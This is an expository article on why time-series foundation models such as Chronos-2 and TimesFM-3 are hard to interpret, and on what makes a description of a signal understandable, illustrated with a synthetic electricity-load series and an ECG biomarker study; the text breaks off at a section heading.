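# Why time-series foundation models are hard to interpret, and what makes a representation of a signal understandable to people

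## How a time-series foundation model turns past values into a forecast

A time series is a list of measurements of one quantity in time order, such as a city's power use every 15 minutes, a patient's heart rate or the load on a server. Forecasters used to build a separate model for each series, or for each collection of similar series. A time-series foundation model is a single large neural network that developers train on many series from many fields. Other people then use it to forecast series outside its training data, usually without further training. These models now lead the public forecasting benchmarks, but their forecasts come without explanations.

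An engineer at a grid operator might have three weeks of electricity demand readings, taken every 15 minutes, and need a forecast for the next day to decide which power stations to start. The 2,016 past readings are the *context*, and the 96 future steps are the *horizon*. *Introducing Timestral* (2026), from the French company Mistral, describes a model whose largest version makes a forecast of this size in 140 milliseconds on an ordinary server processor. Suppose the model puts tomorrow's evening peak 3 gigawatts above today's. Before paying for reserve capacity, the engineer would like to know whether the rise continues a trend, repeats the same weekday last week, or comes from one strange afternoon in the record. If that afternoon was a meter fault, the engineer would also want to know how far the forecast would fall without it.

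Weather data can also change the forecast. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Amazon's current model, compares forecasts of an electricity load made from past load alone, from past load and past weather, and from both plus the weather of the coming days. Adding past weather lowered the error, and adding the coming weather lowered it further. The comparison doesn't show by what rule the weather changes the forecast, or how much of a given peak it accounts for.

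### From readings to input units

Chronos-2 assumes a fixed interval between readings, so the user must resample data from a meter that reports irregularly. The software replaces each missing reading with a zero and sets a flag to mark the gap. The only timing information the network receives is each step's position relative to the start of the forecast, unless the user supplies clock time as an extra series. A daily cycle is therefore 96 steps long in quarter-hourly data and 24 steps long in hourly data.

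Series also differ widely in scale, and *normalisation* removes the difference. Chronos-2 subtracts the mean μ of the context from every value and divides by the standard deviation σ. For the values 10, 12, 14, the mean is 12 and σ is √(8/3), or about 1.63, so the result is −1.22, 0, 1.22. For 1000, 1200, 1400, the mean is 1200 and σ is about 163, which gives the same result, so the network receives identical inputs for the two series. The software stores μ and σ and uses them to restore the units at the end, so the size of a rise in megawatts never passes through the network. After normalising, Chronos-2 applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, sinh⁻¹(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1)), which changes small values little and compresses large ones, so that a spike ten standard deviations above the mean becomes 3.0.

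The scaling rule determines which differences between signals the network can detect. In *Chronos*, Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) built the first Chronos as a language model for numbers. It divides values by their mean absolute value and subtracts nothing, so zeros stay zeros, which is useful when they stand for no sales or no sunlight. Under this rule too, 10, 12, 14 and 1000, 1200, 1400 become the same three values (0.83, 1, 1.17). But 1010, 1012, 1014 become 0.998, 1, 1.002, which is almost a flat line, whereas Chronos-2 would produce the same steep climb as for 10, 12, 14.

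The normalised numbers then have to become units that the network can process. Chronos does this by *binning*. It cuts the range from −15 to +15 into equal bins and replaces each value with the number of its bin, much as a language model replaces a word with its entry in a dictionary. The vocabulary has 4,096 entries, two of which are special markers, leaving 4,094 bins, though later papers tend to round this to 4,096. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) gives the step between bins in the original units as 30s/(B − 1), where s is the mean absolute value and B the number of bins. For a grid with an average load of 30,000 megawatts, the step is about 220 megawatts. In the series that climbs from 1010 to 1014, the whole climb covers roughly half a bin. Chronos also cannot represent values more than 15 times the average, and Ansari and colleagues accept that this could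 rule out series with a strong trend.

Most current models instead take in *patches*, blocks of consecutive values that enter as one unit. Chronos-2 uses patches of 16 values, so the engineer's three weeks become 126 patches of four hours each. For every patch, a small network combines the 16 values with their 16 positions and 16 missing-value flags and turns these 48 numbers into one longer vector. Amazon's researchers chose the patch length for accuracy, and four hours has no special meaning for a power grid. On fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, their model improved on a forecast that simply repeats the last season by 46.9% with patches of 16 values, 44.9% with 32 and 43.2% with 64. Patches of 8 did slightly better on one other benchmark and much worse on a third. In daily data, a patch of 16 values spans 16 days, which is not a whole number of weeks, so it has no tidy meaning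 there either.

### Hidden states and the forecast

Each layer of the network holds a vector for each patch, called a *hidden state*. Each layer updates all the hidden states, mainly through attention, which computes how much information each patch takes from every other patch. Chronos-2 alternates between two forms of attention. One mixes hidden states across time within a single series. The other mixes them across related series at the same position, so a temperature record can affect a demand forecast. The future time steps have their own patches, which start out empty and gain information from layer to layer.

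Google's current model has 20 layers, hidden states of 1,280 numbers and input patches of 32 values, according to its model card, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*. It splits the engineer's 2,016 readings into 63 patches and produces about 1.6 million intermediate numbers, none of them labeled.

The network's final output takes one of several forms. A point forecast is a single number per step. A quantile is a value that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. If the 0.9 quantile for six o'clock is 41 gigawatts, the model gives demand a 90% chance of staying below 41 gigawatts. Chronos-2 produces 21 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99, for all 96 steps in one pass, and the software converts each network output ẑ back to the original units as μ + σ sinh(ẑ). The first Chronos computes a probability for every bin at the next step, samples one bin from those probabilities, appends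 it to the series and repeats. Many such runs give a spread of possible futures.

Sampled paths keep the connection between one step and the next, while the quantiles of Chronos-2 describe each step separately. The engineer can use the quantiles to find the chance of more than 41 gigawatts at six o'clock, and the chance at seven, but not the chance of both. Someone who asks why the model made this forecast could be asking about the middle quantile, the width of the band or one sampled path, and the reasons for each may differ.

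### Elementary patterns and error scores

Nobody knows the true rule behind a city's electricity demand, so researchers can't check an explanation of a demand forecast against it. They therefore often use series they generate from simple formulas. In the table below, t counts time steps, εₜ is random noise with mean zero, and the last column gives the forecast with the smallest expected squared error.

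| Pattern | Formula | Best forecast, h steps after step t |
|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | yₜ = a + bt | a + b(t + h) |
| Sinusoid | yₜ = A sin(2πt/P + φ) | the same curve at t + h |
| First-order autoregression | yₜ = c + ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ, with −1 < ρ < 1 | m + ρʰ(yₜ − m), where m = c/(1 − ρ) |
| Random walk | yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + εₜ | yₜ |
| Level shift | yₜ = a before step τ, a + d from step τ on | a + d, if the shift lasts |

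The slope b, the period P, the persistence ρ and the size d of the jump are *signal properties*, named numerical quantities that describe how a series behaves. Some patterns are easy to confuse by eye, such as a random walk and a short stretch of an autoregression with ρ = 0.95. But if the latest value is 10 units above the mean, the right forecast for the autoregression 96 steps later is less than 0.1 above the mean, while the right forecast for the random walk is still the latest value. A model that forecasts both correctly must somehow respond to the difference between them.

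In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Stein (2026) found that Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto frequently produced poor forecasts for plain trends and periodic signals, even though foundation models' training data contain many such patterns. Further training of Chronos-2 improved some of these cases and made others worse. For Chronos-2's original training, Ansari and colleagues generated 10 million artificial single series from random trends, cycles, autoregressions and similar components. A version trained only on artificial data scored 44.9% on fev-bench, compared with 46.9% for the version trained on the full mixture and 41.9% for one trained only on real data. Training on millions of straight lines therefore doesn't justify assuming that a network contains anything that works like a slope.

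What counts as poor depends on a score. The *mean squared error* over a horizon of H steps is (1/H) Σ(yₜ − ŷₜ)², where yₜ is the outcome and ŷₜ the forecast. Misses of 1, 1 and 4 gigawatts give (1 + 1 + 16)/3 = 6, so a single bad hour can dominate the result. For forecasts that come as a probability distribution, the usual measure is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

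Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and the bracket equals 1 when x is at least the actual outcome y and 0 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, it equals the absolute error. When the forecast consists of quantiles, developers approximate the CRPS with the quantile loss. For a forecast ŷ of the quantile at level q, this loss is q(y − ŷ) when the outcome is above ŷ and (1 − q)(ŷ − y) when it is below. If the forecast 0.9 quantile is 41 gigawatts, the loss is 1.8 when demand is 43 and 0.2 when demand is 39.

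CRPS is measured in the units of the data, so a rise of 5 after an experiment on a model means little without the score from before the experiment. Benchmark tables avoid this problem by dividing the model's CRPS by that of a simple forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle.

Training uses the same kind of formula. Chronos-2 minimises the quantile loss on normalised values, and the first Chronos minimises a classification loss. Ansari and colleagues point out that this classification loss does not account for neighbouring bins being close together. Neither loss has a term that rewards the network for storing a period or a slope in a form that a person could find.

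### The models of late 2026

The leading model has changed quickly this year. Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026, and Google Research's *TimesFM-3* reports a large lead over other models on the major benchmarks. On 15 October Mistral reported that Timestral ranked first on three of them, GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench, with 209 million parameters against roughly 330 million for TimesFM-3. In September The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) listed relative CRPS on GIFT-Eval as 0.456 for TimesFM-3, 0.467 for IBM's PatchTST-FM, 0.474 for its own t0-beta, 0.476 for Datadog's Toto 2.0 and 0.478 for NXAI's TiRex-2. These five scores are within 5% of one another, although the largest model has thirty times as many parameters as the smallest. In the same comparison, Chronos-2, with 120 million parameters, came second to TimesFM-3 on fev-bench.

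These systems differ from those of 2024 in two ways that affect interpretation. The first Chronos accepts at most 512 past values, which cover five days and eight hours of quarter-hourly data, so a forecast for Saturday could not draw on the Saturday before. Chronos-2 accepts 8,192. The older models also mostly handled one series at a time. In October 2025, *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025), the first report on that model, compared ten forecasters, and five of them still could not use related series or outside variables. TimesFM-3, Timestral and Chronos-2 can use these other inputs, so the reason for a forecast may now lie in a different series.

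Much of the interpretability work still concerns the older models. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026), for example, examines the 710-million-parameter version of the first Chronos, which has 24 encoder layers, 24 decoder layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. Each hidden state in that model's encoder corresponds to a single reading, whereas each one in TimesFM-3 corresponds to 32 readings, or eight hours of the engineer's record. Findings about Chronos may well apply to TimesFM-3, but researchers would have to repeat the experiments to know.

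### What a classical forecaster states openly

Older statistical methods show what the engineer is missing. A simple forecaster for quarter-hourly demand could be

ŷₜ = c + 0.6yₜ₋₉₆ + 0.3yₜ₋₆₇₂

that is, a constant plus 0.6 times the demand at the same time one day earlier plus 0.3 times the demand at the same time one week earlier. (The coefficients are invented for illustration.) A statistician estimates them from this one series and reports how uncertain they are. If today's six o'clock reading was a gigawatt too high because of a faulty meter, tomorrow's forecast for that time is 0.6 gigawatts too high, and the engineer can work that out on paper. The standard families of such methods, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, likewise fit a separate model to each series.

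A classical model's coefficients only describe its formula, which may describe the grid badly, and an ARIMA model with many lagged terms is hard to read. Classical methods were also less accurate on fev-bench. Chronos-2's win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that it wins, was about 42 percentage points above that of the best statistical entry, a combination of several classical methods. For monthly or sparser data with a short history, though, Ansari and colleagues themselves recommend a comparison with statistical methods. Some researchers build neural forecasters with readable parts, hoping to make them both accurate and easy to interpret.

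Training fixed the foundation model's weights before the engineer's data existed, and the model uses the same weights for heartbeats and web traffic, so it has no coefficient for the previous day's peak to look up. If the network computes anything like the 0.6 for this series, it does so from the context, and the result exists only in the hidden states while the forecast is being computed. An investigator has to look for it there and then show that the forecast depends on it.

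## Conceptual work: what makes a representation of a signal understandable to a person

Suppose the investigator isolates forty numbers inside the network that determine its forecast of tomorrow's evening peak. The numbers alone would not help the engineer, who thinks about weekdays, cold spells and faulty meters. Somebody has to connect them to these concepts, which is harder for signals than for pictures. People understand a photograph or a paragraph immediately, as Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*. Most are not used to seeing a quantity as a curve over time, so they need expert knowledge or extra tools to interpret it.

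A small artificial series makes a convenient test case. It has 336 hourly load values, in gigawatts, covering 14 days from midnight on day one:

yₜ = 30 + 0.1(t/24) + 4 cos(2π(t − 18)/24) + 2·1[t ≥ 200]

The bracket equals 0 before hour 200 and 1 from then on. Load swings 4 gigawatts above and below its level every day, peaking at 18:00. The level rises by 0.1 gigawatts a day, and at 08:00 on day nine it jumps by 2 gigawatts. The series has no noise, so the arithmetic is exact.

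### Alignment between human concepts and machine variables

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat explanation as communication between a machine and a person who observe the same thing. Hidden causes in the world, called generative factors, produce the observation. The machine represents it as a list of numbers, and the person represents it with named concepts, such as colour or shape. These concepts need not match the hidden causes. For example, most people judge an apple's ripeness by its redness and know nothing of the biology. Communication works if the person can apply the names of their concepts to the machine's numbers without changing what the names mean.

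The paper pictures this as a panel of knobs, one per concept, next to a display of the machine's numbers. For the load series, the knobs might be slope, daily amplitude and size of jump. If the person turns the "slope" knob and one number changes in a regular way, they can label that number "slope". Turning a knob is an intervention, meaning it sets one factor and leaves the others unchanged. Watching recorded data would work less well because slope and amplitude may rise together on a growing grid, so a number that tracks amplitude could be mistaken for one that tracks slope.

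The formal definition says that each machine number Mⱼ meant for human use must have the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ)

Here π(j) identifies the single factor that number j belongs to, Nⱼ is independent noise, and μⱼ is the rule that converts the factor into the number. Every factor that the person understands must have at least one number. Condition D1 requires Mⱼ to stay the same as long as its own factor does, whatever happens to the other factors. Condition D2 requires the average of Mⱼ over the noise to either always rise or always fall as its factor rises. The version of this definition that matters for explanation uses human concepts in place of the generative factors. Machine and human concepts are *aligned* when a person who knows how a human concept changes can predict how the machine's number changes.

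Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 on its own is equivalent to *disentanglement*, a property that researchers have often hoped would make representations interpretable. They conclude that disentanglement is too weak for this. For example, a machine number could depend on slope alone but turn slopes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gigawatts a day into 7, 2, 9 and 4. It would be perfectly disentangled, but nobody could guess its value at a slope of 0.25.

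Ordinary methods can easily produce representations that violate D1. Fitting a straight line plus a daily cycle to the load series by least squares, with no term for the jump, gives a slope of 0.31 gigawatts a day instead of 0.10. Each additional gigawatt in the jump raises the fitted slope by another 0.10 gigawatts a day. The number labeled "slope" therefore depends partly on the jump, and an engineer who read it as the growth rate would expect far too much growth.

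This fault is called *concept leakage*. In the paper's example, a network is trained with correct labels to output the shape and size of small figures, all in the centre of the image. In later images, the figures' positions vary. A second model that receives only the "shape" and "size" outputs can then predict, better than chance, whether a figure is nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. Marconato and colleagues define leakage Λ as the gain in average log-likelihood of the best predictor with access to the supposedly irrelevant concepts over the best predictor without it. They prove that Λ is zero for an aligned representation. Training with correct labels doesn't ensure alignment, and checking the accuracy of each concept doesn't reveal the leakage.

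Requiring one number per concept would rule out some harmless representations. A machine could store the daily cycle as an amplitude of 4 and a peak at 18:00, or as the weights of a cosine and a sine, which are 0 and −4. Moving the peak to 20:00 changes only one human concept but both weights, which become 2 and −3.46. The definition therefore has a looser version that allows mixing only within a block of variables, and only if the person can follow the conversion and undo it. Amplitude and peak time make a sensible block, unlike the paper's counterexample of the shape of a nose and the colour of the sky. Which conversions a person can follow depends on what that person knows, and the paper leaves this to user studies.

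Consistent behaviour also doesn't always determine what a concept should be called. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example in which a machine's "Latin" concepts translate consistently into English ones although the paired words have opposite meanings. Finding the right translation requires another step, such as training a small model to predict the human labels from the machine's concepts, and this can take many labeled examples. For ℓ yes-or-no concepts, Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching an unaligned representation may take up to 2^ℓ examples, while an aligned one needs a number proportional to ℓ. With 20 concepts, that is up to about a million examples compared with on the order of 20.

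The same paper gives reasons why alignment may not be enough. A reader can misunderstand an explanation built from perfectly aligned concepts because they are inattentive, confused or given too much information, and the layout on the screen matters about as much as the content. The machine may also relate its variables differently than people do. People know that heating a piece of metal changes its colour, but a machine can have one variable aligned with temperature and another aligned with colour and no link between them, so raising the temperature variable leaves the colour variable unchanged.

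Approximate alignment can be enough, because people communicate well without agreeing exactly on what their words mean. Alignment also needs to cover only the messages that the two sides exchange. To explain why a classifier calls an apple ripe, the two sides need to agree on what "red" means, but not "blue". For a forecaster of national demand, "slope" has to match what people mean by it only over the range of slopes that occur in demand. The definition sets no threshold for acceptable misalignment, so the tolerance has to be chosen for each application.

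### Four tests for a description of a signal

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent theory that also accounts for what the reader can process, given a fixed vocabulary and limited time. It requires a machine concept to change in the same direction as the reader's concept, which is close to D2, but the size of the change can differ because units are a convention. The model must also combine concepts in ways that the reader can work through. A well-defined rule with a thousand conditions would fail this requirement because no human could use it. If the reader can handle only linear rules, for instance, a rule's value at any point c must equal the average of its values at c + δ and c − δ. The rule c² fails because that average is c² + δ².

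Their remaining requirement is that the output may change only when a shared concept changes. This requirement concerns the model and can't be checked by studying the description, so it belongs with faithfulness.

For signals, this literature suggests four working tests. One is whether the reader can name the unit the description uses. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) quotes a similar demand, that each component should make sense as a single chunk of information that natural language can express. A name alone proves little, though, because it can be unclear what the name refers to. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, a stage in its life or a part still attached to it, and the pointing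 is consistent with all three. The paper also cites an image classifier that had learned to associate the word "wolf" with snow in the background.

The next test guards against this: whether the reader can predict how the unit changes when the signal changes. An engineer who understands "slope" should expect it to increase if demand grows faster and to stay the same if a factory opens on day nine.

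A third test is whether the reader can find the unit in the signal or rebuild the signal from it. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) lists a related requirement, that concepts capture the key features of the input, separately from the requirement that people understand them. An understandable description can still miss key features. For example, "The highest load was 37.4 gigawatts" is easy to name and anticipate, but it leaves out the cycle, the drift and the jump. Signals suit this test well because a reader can point to part of the curve or redraw it.

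The last test is whether the description is short enough to hold in mind.

### Eight descriptions of the same two weeks

The results depend on the reader, who is assumed here to be an engineer who looks at load curves every day but has no training in signal processing. Each of the 336 raw values has an obvious meaning, but there are too many to take in together.

A saliency map scores each hour by how much it affected the output, which might narrow the list to the dozen hours around hour 200. The engineer still can't tell whether the jump, the level after it, the steep morning or the time of day mattered. Marconato and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in a photograph of a red sports car, where you can't tell from the highlighted pixels whether "car", "red" or "sporty" counted. Some methods highlight frequencies instead of hours, but they still don't show what about those frequencies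 mattered.

A *shapelet* is a short characteristic segment that software slides along a series to find the closest match. In this example, it could be the 24 hours from 20:00 on day eight. The engineer would see load climb 2.4 gigawatts between 07:00 and 08:00, but the segment alone wouldn't show that only 0.4 gigawatts of that is the ordinary morning rise. *SigTime* (2025), a visual tool for classifying signals such as heartbeats, pairs shapelets with statistical features.

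A letter can stand for a range of average load over a six-hour block, with *a* for anything below 28 gigawatts, *b* for 28 to 30, and so on up to *f* for anything above 36. Days one and two then read *aadd*, days three to eight *badd*, day nine *bbee*, days ten and eleven *ccee*, and the last three days *ccef*. The jump appears as the change from *badd* to *ccee*. The slow rise shows up only when an average crosses a boundary, so a reader might suspect an event on day three, when nothing happened.

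A Fourier transform rewrites the series as its mean plus waves that complete 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 168 cycles in the window. The largest wave has 14 cycles, one for each day, and an amplitude of 4.09 gigawatts. The extra 0.09 comes from the drift and the jump, which have no single frequency and so contribute to all 168 waves. The waves with 1, 2 and 3 cycles have amplitudes of 1.65, 0.52 and 0.38 gigawatts. If the jump happens a day later, these become 1.51, 0.75 and 0.15, changes the engineer would be unlikely to predict. Jutte and Odyurt (2026), in *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue more generally that Fourier, wavelet and similar components are mathematically meaningful but can be hard to interpret in practice. They favour components chosen for human readers, such as the mean level, the overall trend and changes in amplitude.

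Splitting the series into trend, season and remainder gives three curves that add up to the original. If the trend is a 24-hour moving average, the sudden jump becomes a day-long ramp. The remainder is then nearly a gigawatt too low just before 08:00 on day nine and nearly a gigawatt too high just after, so the engineer has to combine the trend and the remainder to recognise the jump as a single event.

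Fitted signal properties are more compact. The series can be rebuilt exactly from seven numbers: a starting level of 30, a slope of 0.1 a day, a period of 24 hours, an amplitude of 4, a peak at 18:00, and a jump of 2 at hour 200. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) studies the models themselves with a similar vocabulary of seven pattern types, including trends, level shifts, random walks and changes in variance.

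Finally, a sentence can describe the series: "Demand repeats a daily cycle that peaks around 18:00, drifts upwards, and steps up by about 2 gigawatts on the morning of day nine." Its terms resemble the patterns that, according to *Guided by Stars* (2025), experts naturally use to interpret such data, including periodic trends, abrupt changes and local motifs. Ordinary sentences are vague, but *signal temporal logic* is stricter. It combines inequalities with operators such as "eventually" and "globally", each over a stated interval, as *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics* (2025) explains. The statement "Globally from hour 200 to hour 335, load is above 28" is true of the series, and the logic also gives the margin by which it holds, here 0.925 gigawatts.

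| Description | Name the unit? | Anticipate its change? | Find or rebuild? | Short enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values | Yes | Yes | Rebuilds exactly | No, 336 numbers |
| Highlighted points | The hour, but not what matters about it | No | Easy to find, can't rebuild | Yes |
| Shapelet | If the shape is familiar | Partly | Easy to find, rebuilds one day | Yes, as a drawing |
| Symbol string | Yes, a range of load | Large changes only | Rebuilds roughly | Borderline, 56 letters |
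| Fourier coefficients | The daily wave, few others | The daily wave, not the jump | Rebuilds exactly from all of them | Only the main peak |
| Trend, season, remainder | Yes | Mostly, but the jump splits in two | Rebuilds exactly | Yes, as three curves |
| Fitted signal properties | Yes | Yes | Rebuilds exactly here | Yes, seven numbers |
| Sentence | Yes | Direction more than amount | Easy to find, rebuilds roughly | Yes |

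Fitted properties do best partly because a formula with those seven numbers generated the series. Real demand also depends on holidays, weather and strikes, so seven numbers would leave much of it unexplained. A vocabulary can also lack a term it needs, and contradictory measurements can be a sign of this. For example, an engineer without the concept of a jump would find a slope of 0.10 in both the first eight days and the last five, but 0.31 over the full two weeks.

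*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) turns clues of this sort into a measurement. In its example, someone who believes the Earth is flat expects that moving closer to the North Pole always means moving away from the South Pole. Descending into the ocean brings a traveller closer to both, which this person can't explain without the concept of depth. The paper defines a third concept as frustrating two known ones when the sign of the relationship between the two differs from the product of the signs of their relationships with the third. Here, the distances to the two poles are negatively related to each other, but each is also negatively related to depth. The product of those last two signs is positive, so depth frustrates the two distances.

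In 50 simulations of each world, the score was higher for the round Earth than for the flat one (p = 0.005) when it weighted directions in the model's vector space by their effect on the prediction. A version based on plain geometric similarity could not separate the two worlds (p = 0.12). The tests on real data use language and images, so nobody knows yet how well the score would work on signals.

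### Understandable and faithful are separate properties

All eight descriptions are of the load series, and a description can fit the series well without fitting the model that forecasts it. Marconato and colleagues distinguish alignment, which relates the person's concepts to those in the explanation, from faithfulness, which relates the explanation to the numbers inside the model.

An explanation can be understandable but unfaithful to the model. For example, a forecaster that simply copies the last 24 hours predicts that the next evening peak will be 37.4 gigawatts. Someone tells the engineer that the forecast is high because demand has been drifting upwards and because the step on day nine has lasted. This explanation uses familiar terms, fits in a sentence, and refers to things the engineer can find on the chart. But replacing the first 13 days with a flat line removes the drift and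 the step without changing the forecast.

The reverse also happens. Suppose a forecaster works out the seven signal properties and continues the curve from them, but stores them as seven mixtures, each a different weighted sum of all seven. A list of the mixtures is short and matches what the model computes, and anyone who knows the weights can rebuild the series from it. But the engineer can't name any of the mixtures, and increasing the jump by one gigawatt changes all of them.

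Marconato and colleagues call lossless conversion in both directions, which these mixtures allow, a solid basis for faithfulness. It still doesn't show which items the forecast depends on, because a network can hold information that it never uses. Barbiero and colleagues' requirement on outputs addresses this. They compare the small input changes that affect the output with those that affect the concepts, and compute a score that is 0 when the concepts account for all of the output's sensitivity and 1 when they account for none. For the copying forecaster's evening peak and the seven signal properties, the score is about 0.98, because almost any change to the 18:00 reading on day 14 passes straight into the forecast but hardly affects the fitted properties.

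### The description and its reader

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as 12 curves, or leads. A cardiologist who sees tall deflections in leads I and aVL and a low one in lead III recognises left axis deviation, a known sign of trouble in one branch of the heart's conduction system. A patient looking at the same ECG sees wavy lines. Understandability therefore depends at least partly on the reader. Marconato and colleagues similarly observe that the word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to a patient. Rane and colleagues give the example of a young child who watches juice being poured from a wide glass into a tall one and insists that there is now more of it, because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume.

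But some faults affect every reader. Even an expert cannot hold 336 numbers in mind at once or guess the next value of a scrambled scale. The slope of 0.31 misleads novices and experts alike, and may mislead experts more because they have better reason to trust the word "slope". Understandability is better seen as depending on both the representation and the reader.

Of the properties covered by the four tests, a computer can check whether a description rebuilds the signal and whether a number responds to one property, always in the same direction. Only experiments with people can show whether a reader has a name for the unit, guesses its movement correctly or loses track halfway through, because the results depend on the person. A claim that a representation is interpretable is therefore incomplete unless it says for whom. The table's entries for Fourier coefficients would be better for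 a power-systems engineer who works with spectra every day, while a member of the public might struggle with "remainder".

In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) argue that the choice of representation determines how demanding an explanation is, so designers can choose one to suit a particular audience. They add that many explanation tools instead use default representations with hidden assumptions. For time series, Rojat and colleagues found that most methods produced explanations for developers.

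### Concepts that people would have to learn

People can also learn new terms, as they once did with "level shift" and "left axis deviation". A network may rely on patterns that nobody has named yet, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin words for them and learn those words. A good new word, they say, is general enough to be useful in many situations and specific enough to be informative. They also think a new label helps keep people from reading a familiar concept into the model. When OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked the sentiment of reviews, they called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt et al. would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept, and the slope of 0.31 could be marked the same way.

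Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even though a longer description can usually replace them, because long descriptions are awkward to combine, and people who had to describe a house every time would never arrive at "houseboat". They also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once machines outperform people, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what those machines do. This is their answer to the objection that machine concepts will converge on human ones as models improve. They concede that a name alone doesn't bring understanding, and that a concept has to lie within reach of what the learner already knows. Their own demonstration concerns language models, and mostly uses new words to teach a model human ideas, such as the length and variety of answers, rather than to teach people machine concepts.

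Chess provides better evidence that people can learn from machines. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and presented them to four top grandmasters as example positions. All four got better at solving positions of that kind. But top grandmasters are a favourable sample, and a club player might have learned nothing.

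In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a network on Swedish ECGs linked to death certificates. Of the 2.2% of recordings it rated riskiest, 7.0% came from patients who died suddenly of cardiac causes within a year. The standard ultrasound measure had not flagged 86% of this group. A saliency map highlighted a region of the heartbeat but gave no further clue, so the researchers added a second network that generates heartbeats. It took a real beat from a low-risk patient and altered the curve step by step to raise the first network's risk estimate, while keeping the patient's other peculiarities the same.

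The altered beats showed some familiar signs, including left axis deviation, and one that the researchers had not found in the literature. This new sign appeared in lead aVL, where the end of the tall R wave was slurred, while the low-risk beat had a sharp downward S wave. The researchers measured the slurring as the average change in voltage between consecutive samples, from the peak of the R wave to the end of the beat's main spike. They also used a similar measure of how quickly that change varies. Both measures predicted risk in Sweden and the United States about as strongly as left axis deviation. In a smaller Taiwanese sample, the effects were similar in size but not statistically significant.

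Scientific American described the feature as one that a cardiologist could learn to spot. The regressions use computer measurements of it, so they don't show how reliably cardiologists would recognise it by eye. Cardiologists have learned to recognise such shapes before. In 1986 Pedro Brugada noticed a "dolphin-like" waveform in the ECG of a three-year-old with repeated cardiac arrests, a pattern now associated with Brugada syndrome. People can also reason about a shape they can see. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that scattered scar tissue breaks up the electrical wave as it crosses the heart. In the few patients with heart scans, blinded reviewers found signs of such scarring more often among the riskiest tenth.

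The slurred wave does well on the understandability tests, but its faithfulness is less certain. It came from the network's risk estimates, so the network responds to something in the altered beats, but other features changed along with the slur. Models trained on a single lead also ranked patients almost as well as the full model, which the researchers took as a sign of a process spread throughout the heart muscle. The slur in lead aVL may be only the visible part of that process.

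## Theoretical arguments: why pre-trained signal models are hard to read

The network that led researchers to the slurred R wave did one task on one kind of signal, and the researchers still needed a second network to find the slur. Forecasting models that take in all kinds of signals are harder to interpret, for several unrelated reasons. Some of these come from the nature of signals, and others from design choices that developers could change.

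### Input units without a meaning of their own

Researchers who study language models often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. To find out what a feature stands for, they collect the passages on which it is most active. For example, Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, lists a feature of the language model GPT-2 Small under the label "references to the concept of time and clocks", which was written by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how to check such labels automatically. The labeling model writes a short explanation from the most active passages, then uses it to predict where the feature will be active in new passages.

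This procedure depends on a reader being able to say what the passages mean. Suppose a feature in TimesFM-3 is most active on twenty patches of 32 values, all of which climb steeply from below the mean to above it. A reader could label the feature "steep rise", "crosses the mean", "starts low" or, if the patches all come from power grids, "morning". Unlike a word, a normalised value of −0.4 has no dictionary definition. The computer scientist Tengfei Ma lists "No meaningful tokens" among the obstacles to interpretability in *Interpretable time series foundation models for anomaly prediction in sPHENIX* (2025), a talk on monitoring a particle detector.

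Mishra labeled the features of the first Chronos by running artificial series with known properties through the model, without reading examples. He named each feature after the property its activity tracked best, if the correlation was high enough. There were ten possible names, and 82.8% of the 49,152 features received none. An unnamed feature could be noise, a mixture of several properties or a pattern that the artificial series didn't contain, and the count doesn't separate these cases.

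People routinely label features in image models, even though a single pixel, like a single value in a time series, has no fixed meaning, because they recognise the picture around it. Labeling a time-series feature likewise depends on recognising whole stretches of the signal, and an engineer who looks at load curves every day will recognise some. *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* also reports features that match coherent temporal patterns. The lack of meaning in individual values therefore makes labeling slower and less certain, but not impossible.

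### Several laws can fit the same window

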